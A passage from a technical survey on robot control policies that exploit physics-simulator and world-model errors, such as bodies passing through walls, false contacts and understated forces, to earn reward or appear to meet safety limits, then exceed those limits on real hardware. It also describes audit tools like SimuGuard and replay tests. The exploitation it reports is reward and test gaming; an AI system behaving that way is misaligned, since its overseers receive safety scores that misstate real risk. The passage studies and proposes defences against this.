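The same paper calculates how large the reversals can be. Suppose each step's score lies between 0 and 1, as the jar cost does, and the two models' probabilities for what happens next differ by at most 0.001. With γ = 0.99, which makes roughly the next 100 steps count, total scores run from 0 to 100 and the models can disagree about a pair of policies by up to 9 points in each direction. With γ = 0.9, or roughly ten steps, the maximum is 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 10. Small errors can thus matter much more in long tasks. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, but a robot's positions and forces are continuous.

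### Policies trained in learned world models

Much of the recent evidence for active search comes from world models, neural networks that learn from recorded data to predict what will happen next. A policy can train inside one as it would in a physics engine. According to *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), exploitation concentrates in situations that the data barely cover. Its example is a maze where a simulated agent reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. The contact rules of a physics engine don't come from a dataset, but they also work well in some situations and badly in others, so a similar search is possible.

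Training can also make the model's errors worse. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy's actions drift during training away from those in the world model's data, so the model has to predict situations that are rare in that data. In the paper's example, the model predicts a successful grasp where the real gripper fails, and such false successes reward the policy for drifting further in the same direction.

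In a cube task in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the robot's policy settled on moving in front of the cube after the first round of reinforcement learning, because the world model predicted that movement badly. Policies trained in a refined version of the model grasped more precisely, which suggests that the error had sustained the behaviour.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, study a case closer to a safety constraint. Their world model learned to predict the motion of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and the contacts at its knees and feet. Training rewarded walking at the commanded speed and penalised unwanted knee contacts. It also subtracted a penalty wherever the world model's predictions were uncertain, and the researchers varied the weight of that penalty.

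With a weight of 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards inside the world model, but on the dynamics the model was supposed to imitate, the robot often hit things it shouldn't have touched or failed to walk at all. With a weight of 1, it walked well. Since only the weight changed, the low-weight failures probably happened because training moved into situations the network predicted badly. The penalty for knee contacts was one of several, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy with a fixed safety budget would behave.

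*PlayWorld* (2026) built a video world model from 30 hours of robot play and used it to predict the success rates of 18 policies. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates. Those policies had learned from human demonstrations, so they had not been selected for their scores in the world model. *PlayWorld* then trained policies inside the world model, which improved their success on the real robot. But when training went on for too long, success could keep rising in the world model while it fell on the real robot, as we would expect if training actively searches for the model's errors.

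The same researchers also saw cases where exploiting the model's errors did little harm. In several runs with less accurate world models, policies learned actions that scored well in the model but made no sense in reality, and the policies often still worked on the robot. The researchers suggest that the policies had learned these actions for situations that never arise in reality. By the same reasoning, a wedge on the arm's usual path to the tin would cause harm on every reach. The researchers report no figures for how often either outcome occurred.

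Training can exploit errors in the score as well as in the simulated motion. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a model that interprets images and text judged a simulated robot's performance on a nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Some policies show little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual rewards differed only slightly when swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It attributes this to predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which fits the theory about long tasks. The task doesn't involve handling objects, so the result provides little evidence about contact.

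### Errors that overstate the cost

Training tends to keep policies whose cost the simulator understates, even if the simulator overstates cost just as often across all policies. The errors that remain after training therefore make policies dangerous more often than too cautious. In the earlier example, 16% of candidates get a simulated cost of 25 or less, and another 16% get 35 or more. Training discards the second group. Among the candidates that look safe, the simulator underestimates the cost by 7.6 on average, although its average error across all candidates is zero. A team that checked the simulator on randomly chosen policies would find no bias.

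Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured a similar imbalance in cost critics, the neural networks that many training algorithms use to predict future cost. For both algorithms they tested, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 runs.

When a policy is over its cost budget, training favours actions with a low predicted cost, including many whose cost the critic underestimates. Overestimates spread less because the policy avoids actions with a high predicted cost. Gao and colleagues took their true costs from the simulator, so the critics' errors are in addition to any errors in the simulator's contact physics.

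A simulator that overstates the harm from every option makes a policy too cautious. If the simulated jar is too stiff, every impact produces too much force, and the arm may learn to move more slowly than it needs to. Li and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they set the weight of their uncertainty penalty to 2 or more. The robot often stood still or made only small movements.

Engineers can also overstate costs on purpose, for instance by training against an upper bound on the real cost where they can calculate one. But a modest margin may not offset selection. If the simulator added 5 to every cost in the example, only 2.3% of the unsafe candidates would look safe, but there would still be a 37% chance that at least one of 20 would.

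## Recorded exploits and safety limits broken on hardware

Policies have exploited contact errors in simulation to earn more reward, but those experiments had no safety limit. Other policies have met safety limits in simulation and then broken them on hardware, but the limits rarely concerned contact, and few studies traced the cause. No study has yet shown a policy that lowers its safety cost by exploiting a contact error and then causes harm on a real robot.

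### Contact errors exploited for reward

In 2020, Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. One team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders. The environment had walls, boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. Dharna and colleagues describe the experiment and quote the researchers on the tricks the agents found.

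One trick relied on a dynamics error in the simulator's contact physics. The seekers had learned to jump over walls from ramps, so the hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into the corner of the play space at an angle that sent them through the wall and out of reach. A real wall would have stopped them. Training kept the behaviour because removing ramps helped the hiders win. This fits the definition of exploitation, except that it involves reward instead of safety cost.

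In box surfing, another of the agents' tricks, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box can't do this, because pushing yourself forward pushes the box back. The simulated agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground, so moving forward didn't push the box back, and friction carried it along with them. This is also a dynamics error, but it comes from how the agents move, so correcting only the contact physics would not fix it.

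In an even earlier exploit, which needed no physics error, the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, because the first version of the playground had no edges. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated humanoid as an example of how a contact measurement can mislead even when the physics is right. Batra and colleagues (2024) were searching for varied ways of walking, which they classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. When they removed the rule that ends a run if the robot's torso drops too low, the robot fell over and slid along on its hips, with both feet off the ground almost all the time. A safety cost that counted only foot impacts would give this robot a nearly perfect score while it dragged its body across the floor, which would be a proxy error.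 However, the algorithm was designed to find unusual foot-contact values, so ordinary training might not find this gait.

### Inserting a peg in Bullet and Midas

In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) studied penetration in a robot task by comparing a policy trained in Bullet with one trained in their own simulator, also called Midas, which doesn't let bodies overlap. Midas assigns nearby surfaces an energy that rises steeply as the gap between them closes, and it checks the path between successive positions for collisions.

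The task was to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 mm into a container with an inner radius of 40 mm. The policy received the cylinder's position and set the gripper's velocity in three directions. It earned reward for moving the cylinder down inside the container, plus a bonus of 100 to 200 for reaching the target depth, with more for finishing quickly. The reward did not discourage force or overlap. The training settings were the same in both simulators.

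| | Midas | Bullet |
|---|---|---|
| Success after about 20 training rounds, 5 mm gap | over 90% | about 75% |
| Inserted cylinders that ended in a possible position, 5 mm gap | 100% | 5% |
| Success after 20 training rounds, 1 mm gap | 85% | 2% |

For the second row, Chen and colleagues ran 200 tests after 30 rounds of training and recorded the final position of each successfully inserted cylinder. A cylinder overlaps the container wall if its centre is more than 5 mm from the container's axis. With the Bullet policy, 95% of the final positions were beyond that limit.

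Midas's perfect score in that row comes from the engine, which would keep any policy's cylinder inside the circle however carelessly the policy moved. The score therefore doesn't show that training in Midas produced a more careful policy. Bullet's 5% is the informative figure, because it shows that most of the insertions that earned the Bullet policy its bonus ended in a position no real cylinder could occupy.

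Even so, the experiment doesn't prove exploitation, because Chen and colleagues didn't run the Bullet policy in Midas or either policy on a real robot. A real wall would have stopped the cylinder from moving so far sideways, but the cylinder might still have slid down to the target depth while pressing against the wall. In that case the overlap was a side effect, and the real insertion would succeed with an unknown force on the container. Exploitation is the more likely explanation for at least some of the successes, because overlap wasn't penalized and a policy that ignores the wall doesn't have to position the cylinder accurately.

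Bullet could also be too strict. According to Chen and colleagues, it keeps a fixed 1 mm margin around objects. In a separate test, a gripper could fit beams of 5 mm, 9 mm and 9.9 mm into a 10 mm notch in Midas, but only the 5 mm beam in Bullet. The gap in the harder cylinder task was also 1 mm, which may be why training in Bullet almost completely failed there. Engineers therefore can't correct for Bullet's contact errors by assuming they always make a task look easier.

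Penetration can also spoil a motion that was not learned through training. Chen and colleagues had a simulated gripper pick up a cup with walls 2 mm thick, using the same motor commands in both engines. In Bullet, one jaw passed through the cup, which then stayed stuck to the gripper when the jaws opened. A program that checked only whether the gripper had dropped the cup would have counted this as a successful grip.

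*ConCent* provides evidence from real robots, although it also concerns reward. Policies trained without its contact constraints failed to transfer reliably to real tasks such as insertion, which the paper attributes to training that exploits unrealistic contacts. The experiments had no safety limit, so they don't show whether this exploitation also made the robots more dangerous.

### A race car and a quadruped that exceeded their budgets

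As and colleagues tested whether a safety limit met in simulation also holds on a real robot. For each method, they trained five policies entirely in simulation, each from a different random seed. They then ran each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, which makes 25 car runs and 50 Go1 runs per method.

The car had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles, which were tyres in the real-world version. Each step within an obstacle's radius added the car's kinetic energy to the cost, so hitting a tyre fast added more than touching it gently. Each step outside the arena added 1. On the real car, a motion-capture system measured position, from which the researchers estimated speed. The cost doesn't use contact force, so it doesn't depend on how well a physics engine models a car hitting a tyre.

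The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was 1 for every step in which any joint went past 75% of its limit in either direction. This cost is a proxy for leg collisions, with a safety margin, because the legs can hit each other before the joints reach their limits. Such collisions can damage the robot or make it fall. As and colleagues chose this measure because the real robot measures its joint angles accurately.

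With plain domain randomization, the policies stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it on both real robots, "dramatically" according to the researchers. Their own method, SPiDR, adds to the cost wherever randomized simulators predict different next states, and its policies stayed within the budget on both robots. The paper plots the real-world costs but doesn't give the numbers, so the table shows whether each method stayed within the budget.

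| Method | Real race car | Real Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | over budget | over budget |
| Domain randomization, training budget cut to 7.5 | over budget | not reported |
| Domain randomization, training budget cut to 0 | over budget | not reported |
| SPiDR | within budget | within budget |
| RAMU | not reported | fell in most trials |

Lowering the cost budget used in training reduced the real car's cost, but not by enough. With a budget of 0, the algorithm never found a policy that met it, even in simulation.

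RAMU is an earlier method that trains in a single simulator and makes pessimistic estimates of what could go wrong. On the Go1, its policies followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling. The falls are weak evidence about safety limits because RAMU's policies could barely walk on the real robot. RAMU trained without domain randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed.

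The result for domain randomization looks fairly solid, because the researchers repeated the Go1 experiment with a different training algorithm and the policies again met the limit only in simulation. SPiDR's success is less certain, because As and colleagues used the real robots to choose how heavily it penalises disagreement. They started with a large penalty and reduced it until the cost measured on the robots came close to the limit. They report that the first, most cautious setting was already safe, but there was no independent test of the later settings.

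A plausible cause of the car's failure is that its training simulator used a simplified model that ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground. A car taking a bend with a radius of 1 m at 3 m/s needs a sideways force of about 0.9 times its weight. If the tyres can supply only 0.6 times its weight, the real car slides wide, while the simulated car can stay on course. The real car also often overshot its goal, which suggests that the policies drove too fast for its actual grip.

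As and colleagues also tested the car policies in a second simulator that includes tyre forces and more detailed motors. The policies trained with domain randomization exceeded the budget there too. Widening the training range for the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not bring them within the budget, probably because no throttle setting adds the missing tyre forces.

The test in this second simulator comes close to the counterfactual test for exploitation. Without any changes, the policies that met the limit with the simplified car broke it with a more realistic one. They had also driven fast during training in the flawed simulator and received falsely low costs for it. The car policies therefore probably exploited a dynamics error. The second simulator changed both the tyres and the motors, so the results don't show which mattered more. Neither change involves the physics of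 hitting an obstacle.

Training can produce a policy that is safe only in the simulator even when the simulator's error is no larger than usual. An example from As and colleagues proves this. A robot chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In round numbers, the simulator puts the chance of reaching that state at 55% for the first action and 50% for the second. The true chances are 60% and 55%, and the budget allows 55%. Training picks the first action because it earns more, so the real robot exceeds its budget, whereas the second action would have been safe. The simulator underestimates both chances by five percentage points, but the first action passes only because of that error.

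The cause is less clear for the Go1. The simulated robot's joints must have moved differently from the real ones, so the simulator's dynamics were wrong, but the error could be in how it modeled the motors, foot contact or the weight of the body. Nobody has reported running the same Go1 policies in a corrected simulator, so the evidence so far shows only a transfer failure.

### Torque limits with mixed results

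In *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a learned policy broke the limits on a real robot's motors an average of 10.04 times per second, mostly by demanding too much torque (turning force) from the joints. In simulation, it broke the torque limits 3.14 times per second. The policy did worse on the real robot, but it isn't an example of a policy that was safe only in simulation, because it broke its limits there too.

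The same study then added a filter that adjusts the policy's commands at every step to keep the robot within its limits. With the filter, the simulated robot broke no limits, but the real one still exceeded some joint speed limits. This counts as simulator-only safety but isn't evidence of exploitation, because the compliance came from a filter that engineers added rather than from behaviour that training had selected. A dynamics error is the likely cause, but the study doesn't isolate one.

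Some simulated limits also hold on real hardware. *CaT* (2024) trained a four-legged robot under a torque limit by randomly cutting off its future reward when it exceeded the limit. The real robot then climbed a platform almost as high as itself while staying within that limit. Climbing involves a lot of contact, so a simulated limit can hold even when the robot touches things. But torque depends on the robot's own motors, which engineers can measure and model in advance, and they know far less about a jar or a person that the robot might touch.

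### Collisions with and without a shield

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, report a high collision rate on a real robot, but this result doesn't show that a simulated safety limit failed. Their robot, a Stretch 2, had to follow ordinary-language instructions to drive to one of three marked areas in a 2.5 by 1.8 metre space. They tested its policy with and without a shield, a program that checks the robot's laser distance readings and replaces any action that would take it towards an obstacle less than 20 cm away.

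The robot collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%) without the shield and in none of 18 with it. It reached its goal in 11 episodes in both conditions. The shield intervened at 7.8% of steps.

Training set no safety budget, so the policy hadn't met one in simulation. In the simulated indoor task, the robot earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.01 for every step and 0.2 for a collision, which also ended the episode. A robot that isn't going to find its goal therefore loses less by colliding at once than by wandering for more than about 20 steps. Even without any simulator error, a policy could collide fairly often because the collision penalty was so small.

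The 27.8% collision rate without a shield on the real robot can't be compared with a simulated rate, because Corsi and colleagues don't report one for the version they tested there. A policy for a related task had a violation rate of 1.3% in simulation without a shield, but it had an overhead view of the room, which the version on the real robot lacked.

The researchers attribute the real robot's lower success rate to noise and drift in its position tracker. These problems could also have caused collisions, but they affect what the policy observes and are separate from dynamics, readout and proxy errors. The experiment shows that a check based on real sensor readings can prevent an unsafe policy from causing collisions. It provides no evidence of exploitation, and it can't show how much of the danger came from moving the policy from simulation to hardware.

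### Replaying simulated driving tests on a real track

Engineers who test self-driving cars can measure disagreement about safety between simulation and reality more directly, by running a scenario in simulation and then staging it on a closed track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. They built a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and used a motorised pedestrian dummy on the real track.

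In every test, the car turned right at a junction where a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then carried on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped for. A test counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe with only safe tests nearby.

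| Test, by simulated result | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

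Eight track runs repeated tests that were unsafe in simulation. Five of them (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Another 15 runs repeated tests that were safe in simulation, and 14 of them (93.3%) were also safe on the track. The other was a near miss in the third marginal test, where the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

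The simulated distance was a poor guide to this danger, since only one of the seven tests had a larger simulated distance. Unsafe simulated runs with slightly different timings were a better warning. On the track, even one of the supposedly robust tests came within 0.29 m of the limit. A team that checks only the margin in a single simulated run can therefore miss a fragile result.

Some of the variation came from the track tests, where the researchers started the dummy by hand after a countdown and the car's starting position depended on GPS. They also simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The simulated paths differed from one another despite identical inputs, but they differed far more from the real path. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) treats such variation between repeated simulations as separate from the gap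 between simulation and reality, though it makes the gap harder to measure. The simulator might therefore also have produced the near miss in some runs.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find out why the car behaved unsafely. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the near miss, it kept switching between giving way and overtaking. Contact physics did not contribute to either failure, since the danger arose before the car touched anything. The distance limit was also a rough proxy for harm. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m from it, so a pedestrian 2.3 m from the centre could be 0.2 m from the bumper or 1.35 m from the side.

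This is at most a transfer failure, because the researchers tested existing software and didn't train it or select it for its scores in their simulator. Agreement may be lower than 93.3% for a policy trained in simulation, since training favours policies whose danger the simulator understates.

Replacing simulated parts with real ones step by step can help show why simulated and real results disagree. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) describes tests of a small physical car in four settings, from full simulation through two mixed set-ups to the real world. Some failures appeared in one setting but not in another, and comparing the settings showed which parts of the gap between simulation and reality were responsible.

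*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on self-driving systems at several companies. Participants said that safety evidence from simulation doesn't always transfer to real vehicles, and they mentioned sensors, reflections, materials and physical interactions as sources of the problem. Their accounts suggest that the problem is familiar in industry, but they don't show how often a car that passes in simulation is unsafe on the road.

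### The shortage of contact-force evidence

None of these hardware studies set a limit on contact force in simulation and then measured that force on the real robot. One reason is that contact force is harder to constrain. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) explains that engineers can build torque and joint limits directly into a simulator, but not limits on the force of the ground on a robot's feet. That force results from the whole motion, so training has to discourage high values.

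*FORGE* (2024) tested policies on real robots in assembly tasks, including some trained with IndustReal, an earlier method for moving such tasks from simulation to hardware. The IndustReal policies received no force readings and were not trained to avoid excessive force. How hard the robot pushed depended largely on the controller gains, which set how strongly it corrects a position error. If a policy commands the gripper to move to a point 5 mm inside a solid part, the robot pushes with 5 N at a gain of 1,000 N/m and 25 N at 5,000 N/m.

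Those policies had no simulated force limit to break, so the result is not an example of simulator-only safety or of exploitation. It does show how a policy could meet a force limit in simulation and exceed it on hardware without any contact error. Raising the gains on the real robot to make it more precise also makes it push harder, and the simulated forces then come from a controller with lower gains than the robot's.

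Reports of actual damage are even rarer in this literature. Tests by Cha and colleagues clearly damaged cardboard boxes, whose seams came apart, but no simulated policy was involved. The block-striking experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to showing the full chain from simulator error to damage on hardware. The policy trained in the corrected simulator did better on the real arm than the one trained in MuJoCo, which suggests that contact errors caused many of the failures. But the experiment had no safety budget, and the failures may have been harmless misses.

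Kim and colleagues reviewed research on safety in long robotic manipulation tasks and found weak formal support for safety claims where contact matters and too few safety benchmarks for manipulation. They call for more evidence on whether safety carries over from simulation to real robots. Because so few teams measure contact force both in simulation and on real robots, the lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that policies rarely exploit contact errors to meet a safety limit.

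## Tests for compliance that depends on simulator error

The counterfactual test for exploitation needs a corrected simulator, but a team rarely knows in advance which errors its simulator has. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that searches recorded episodes for signs of a contact error, then checks whether the error determined the outcome. They audited task completion, not compliance with safety limits, but the same method could test whether compliance with a force limit depends on a contact error.

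### How SimuGuard audits an episode

SimuGuard attaches to a benchmark's own evaluation program. At every physics step, it records the motor commands, the position and velocity of every body, and every contact with its impulse and penetration depth. In RoboTwin, the benchmark where the can flew out of the basket, a step lasts 4 milliseconds. Recording slows the simulation but doesn't alter it. All 59 object trajectories that the researchers compared were identical with the tool on and off.

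SimuGuard then flags contact artifacts, motions that start at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity accounts for. An object becomes a candidate if it touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s within one step. It must also travel at least 4 cm in the next 240 milliseconds. Two filters remove ordinary motion. The first keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times √(2gΔz), the speed it would gain by falling through the height Δz that it dropped. A can that has dropped 5 cm should be moving at about 1 m/s, so it would have to exceed 1.5 m/s. The second filter discards objects that the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves.

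SimuGuard replays an episode by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded motor commands from the first step. In one check, all 96 replays of failed episodes matched their recordings bit for bit. Small omissions can make a replay give the wrong outcome. RoboTwin's success check uses how far the robot was told to open its gripper, and when the researchers left that value out, only 7 of 12 replays gave the right outcome.

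Finally, SimuGuard reruns the episode with one solver parameter changed. For its main results, SimuGuard limited the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 1 m/s. The limit applied only to the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. The rerun is identical to the recording until the limit takes effect, so any later difference comes from the limit.

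### The false contact in PhysX 5.3.1

At the start of an artifact in the can task, PhysX typically reported that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 mm. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so the overlap could not be real.

PhysX measures the distance between convex shapes with a standard method called GJK, which builds triangles from the shapes' corner points as it searches for the two closest points. Version 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use if

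|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

The quantity on the left is the square of twice the triangle's area, with lengths in metres. Because the threshold is fixed, it rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX discards it even though it isn't thin. The search then ends early with two points that aren't the closest. PhysX can then pick the wrong face of the basket's thin wall based on these points, and report the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap.

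PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, so a right triangle with equal short sides now fails only if those sides are shorter than about 0.3 mm. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. It returned all 20 of the false contacts they had traced when using the old threshold but none of them with the new one, and the depths of four real contacts did not change. Changing only this constant in RoboTwin's engine cut the number of scripted can demonstrations with an artifact from 18 to 1, out of 60 starting scenes.

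### What the replays changed

The main audit covered LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, on five tasks with thin-walled containers. On replay with the separation limit, 21 of its 40 failures with an artifact became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with an artifact became failures. Its success rate over the 260 episodes rose from 83.1% to 87.3%.

The ten lost successes are the closest parallel to simulator-only safety, because a good result disappeared when the physics changed. For example, a can that is ejected sometimes lands back in the basket, and the benchmark counts that as a success. The limit probably did not cause the ten failures, since it changed no outcomes in 133 control episodes without an artifact.

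Repairing the threshold is a more direct test. The repair raised LingBot-VA's successes from 89 to 98 in 100 new episodes, and a second policy, HyVLA, went from 179 to 196 successes in 200. It also made the simulated ranking of five policies nearly match their ranking on a real robot, with a rank correlation of 0.97, up from 0.40 before the repair. However, five policies are a small sample, and the real tasks only partly matched the simulated ones.

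On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 clips flagged by the detector (92.5%) physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of flagged episodes contained a real artifact. A reviewer found one missed artifact in 200 unflagged episodes, so the detector is useful for choosing which episodes a person should watch. Too many of its flags are false to correct a score without that review.

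For safety, a bigger limitation is that the detector detects objects that move too fast, while many errors that hide harm cause no sudden motion. If a forearm is wedged between the jar and a divider, it stays still and the opposing forces cancel in the reading, so SimuGuard would flag nothing. The audit also covered finished policies evaluated in the engine, so it shows that some outcomes depended on an error, but not that training had selected the behaviour for that reason.

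### Applying the replay to a force limit

To test the 150 N limit in the jar example, a team would replace the success check with the safety cost. It would also focus on reaches that complied with the limit, because harm in those reaches may go undetected.

The easiest test is to recompute the safety metric from the raw contacts without changing the physics. For the wedged forearm, this replaces the misleading net force reading with the separate forces from the jar and the divider. Since the motion is the same, any difference in the metric is readout error.

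If the physics itself is in doubt, the team can rerun the flagged reaches with a correction around the suspect contact. The formula that Zhou and colleagues use for success rates works for a cost too:

C_replay = (1/N) × [Σ c_e + Σ_A (r_e − c_e)]

Here N is the number of reaches, c_e is the recorded cost of reach e, r_e is its cost on replay, and the second sum covers only the set A of flagged reaches. Suppose 200 reaches have a total cost of 16, or 0.08 per reach, which is within the budget of 0.1. If the cost of the flagged reaches rises from 2 to 14 on replay, the corrected cost is 28/200 = 0.14, which is over budget.

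The team also has to replay reaches with suspiciously high costs, or its correction will be biased upwards. In one episode of LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the engine reported a contact 242.8 mm deep and a force of 412 N between a mug and a microwave's plate, but MuJoCo's own distance query put them 1.4 mm apart. Under a 150 N limit, this false contact would have counted as a violation.

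Unflagged reaches also need checking. If the simulated cost is 0.08 and each hidden violation adds 1, hidden violations in 2% of reaches would use up the rest of the budget. A team would have to check about 150 randomly chosen reaches and find no hidden violations to rule out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence. Finding none in 30 reaches would rule out only rates above about 10%.

A replay repeats the recorded commands, so the arm can't react when the jar moves differently in the corrected simulator. The replay can show why a particular reach had a low cost. To estimate the policy's expected cost there, the team needs new runs in which the policy chooses the actions.

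The way a simulator splits force among several contact points can depend on its solver, as Le Lidec and colleagues and the 2026 force-prediction paper *Learning to Predict Contact Force Distributions from Vision Leveraging Object Geometry Priors* both warn. Adding up the forces between the forearm and the jar is therefore safer than comparing the force at each contact point with the limit. Even that total can depend on the simulated stiffness when the forearm is wedged.

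Checks for simulator error can start with extreme readings. *PAC-ACT* (2026) compared four policies against a 60 N safety threshold over the same 50 random seeds. One had a median peak force of 8.35 N but a maximum of 7,349 N, and another reached 8,452.5 N, about the weight of 860 kg. Few robot arms can push that hard, so brief impact spikes or solver errors probably produced these readings. The policy that *PAC-ACT* trained never exceeded 120.9 N. Without the raw contact data, it is hard to tell whether this policy had learned to touch things more gently or to avoid contacts that made the readings spike.

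### Smaller steps, more iterations and different stiffness

A team can also look for simulator errors without suspecting a particular one, by making the simulation more precise and checking whether the policy still complies. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of accepted trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding any behaviour that no longer succeeds.

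Halving the time step exposes contacts that the engine would otherwise miss. In the earlier example, a fingertip slipped through a thin shelf divider between checks at 120 steps per second. At 240 steps per second, starting from the same position, the fingertip is still on the near side of the divider at the next check, so the engine pushes it back and reports a collision.

Halving the time step once may not be enough. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, simulated a robot emptying a bin of utensils onto a wire dish rack. With time steps of 20, 10 and 2 milliseconds, the simulation had visible faults, such as objects rattling or passing through each other. The faults disappeared only at 1 millisecond. A comparison between 20 and 10 milliseconds would have used two faulty simulations, so a team should keep reducing the step until the safety metric stops changing. CENIC adjusts the step automatically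 to keep the estimated error below a chosen level. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) also uses adaptive steps, which shrink only around each contact.

The comparison has to include forces as well as motion. When Kurtz and Castro simulated a peg wedged in a gripper with an older integration method, the contact forces were already noisy while the positions still looked right. The simulated gripper later dropped the peg.

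Smaller time steps can't reveal an error that is part of the contact model. In MuJoCo, the small gap under sliding objects doesn't vanish as the step shrinks, and soft contacts stay soft. With a 1-millisecond step and default settings, a falling four-legged robot sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground in MuJoCo, compared with 6.4 mm in CENIC at the same fixed step.

Running more solver iterations helps reveal forces that the solver underestimated because it stopped early. Suppose the 10 kg arm that presses a 0.5 kg jar against a wall now moves at 0.2 m/s. At 120 steps per second, the engine calculates a force of 93 N after ten iterations and 219 N after fifty, while the fully solved value is 240 N. The policy therefore passes the 150 N limit with ten iterations but not with fifty. *WristMimic* (2026) raised the number of position iterations in PhysX from 4 to 10 to stop objects from penetrating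 each other during grasps.

But extra iterations can also make a bad contact worse. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 positions in its basket, most of which overlapped the basket. Raising the position iterations from 10 to 32 and the velocity iterations from 1 to 8 nearly doubled the can's typical exit speed, from 8.77 to 16.78 m/s. A smaller time step could have a similar effect, because removing a 20 mm overlap in one step requires a speed of 5 m/s with a 4-millisecond step and 10 m/s with a 2-millisecond step. A result that gets more extreme in a finer simulation suggests that the engine is accurately solving an incorrect contact.

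Stiffness needs varying too, since the same impact can meet the 150 N limit at one stiffness and exceed it at another. By trying a range of values, the team can find the stiffness at which the policy stops complying. The simulator can't show whether the real jar's stiffness is above or below that value, so the team needs to measure it.

### When the correction changes the task

A serious difficulty with all of these tests is that changing a parameter affects ordinary contacts as well as faulty ones. When Zhou and colleagues kept the 1 m/s separation limit on for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success at placing objects in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. Only two of the original 20 episodes contained an artifact, so the permanent limit had probably made the task itself harder, and the drop alone does not show that the policy had relied on violent separations.

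The change can also make a task easier. When the limit was on from the first step, both can-task failures that had no artifact became successes in replay. Making the can ten times heavier raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 74.4% to 95.6%, but the engine still threw the heavier can out 90% of the time in the test with 300 positions.

Even a correct repair can make a replay fail. The smaller threshold in PhysX slightly alters normal grasps, so recorded commands gradually stop matching the scene. Of 197 unflagged successes replayed in the repaired engine, 27 failed. The policy's success rate rose in new runs, where it could respond to current observations.

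A team testing the jar policy can limit this problem by keeping the correction as brief and local as possible, and by also applying it to control reaches with no suspected error. If the correction raises the average cost of flagged reaches by 0.6 and that of the controls by 0.02, the error probably explains the difference. If it raises both by 0.3, the correction has probably changed how hard the task is, and the result is weak evidence of whether the policy depends on an error.

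### Running the policy in a second engine

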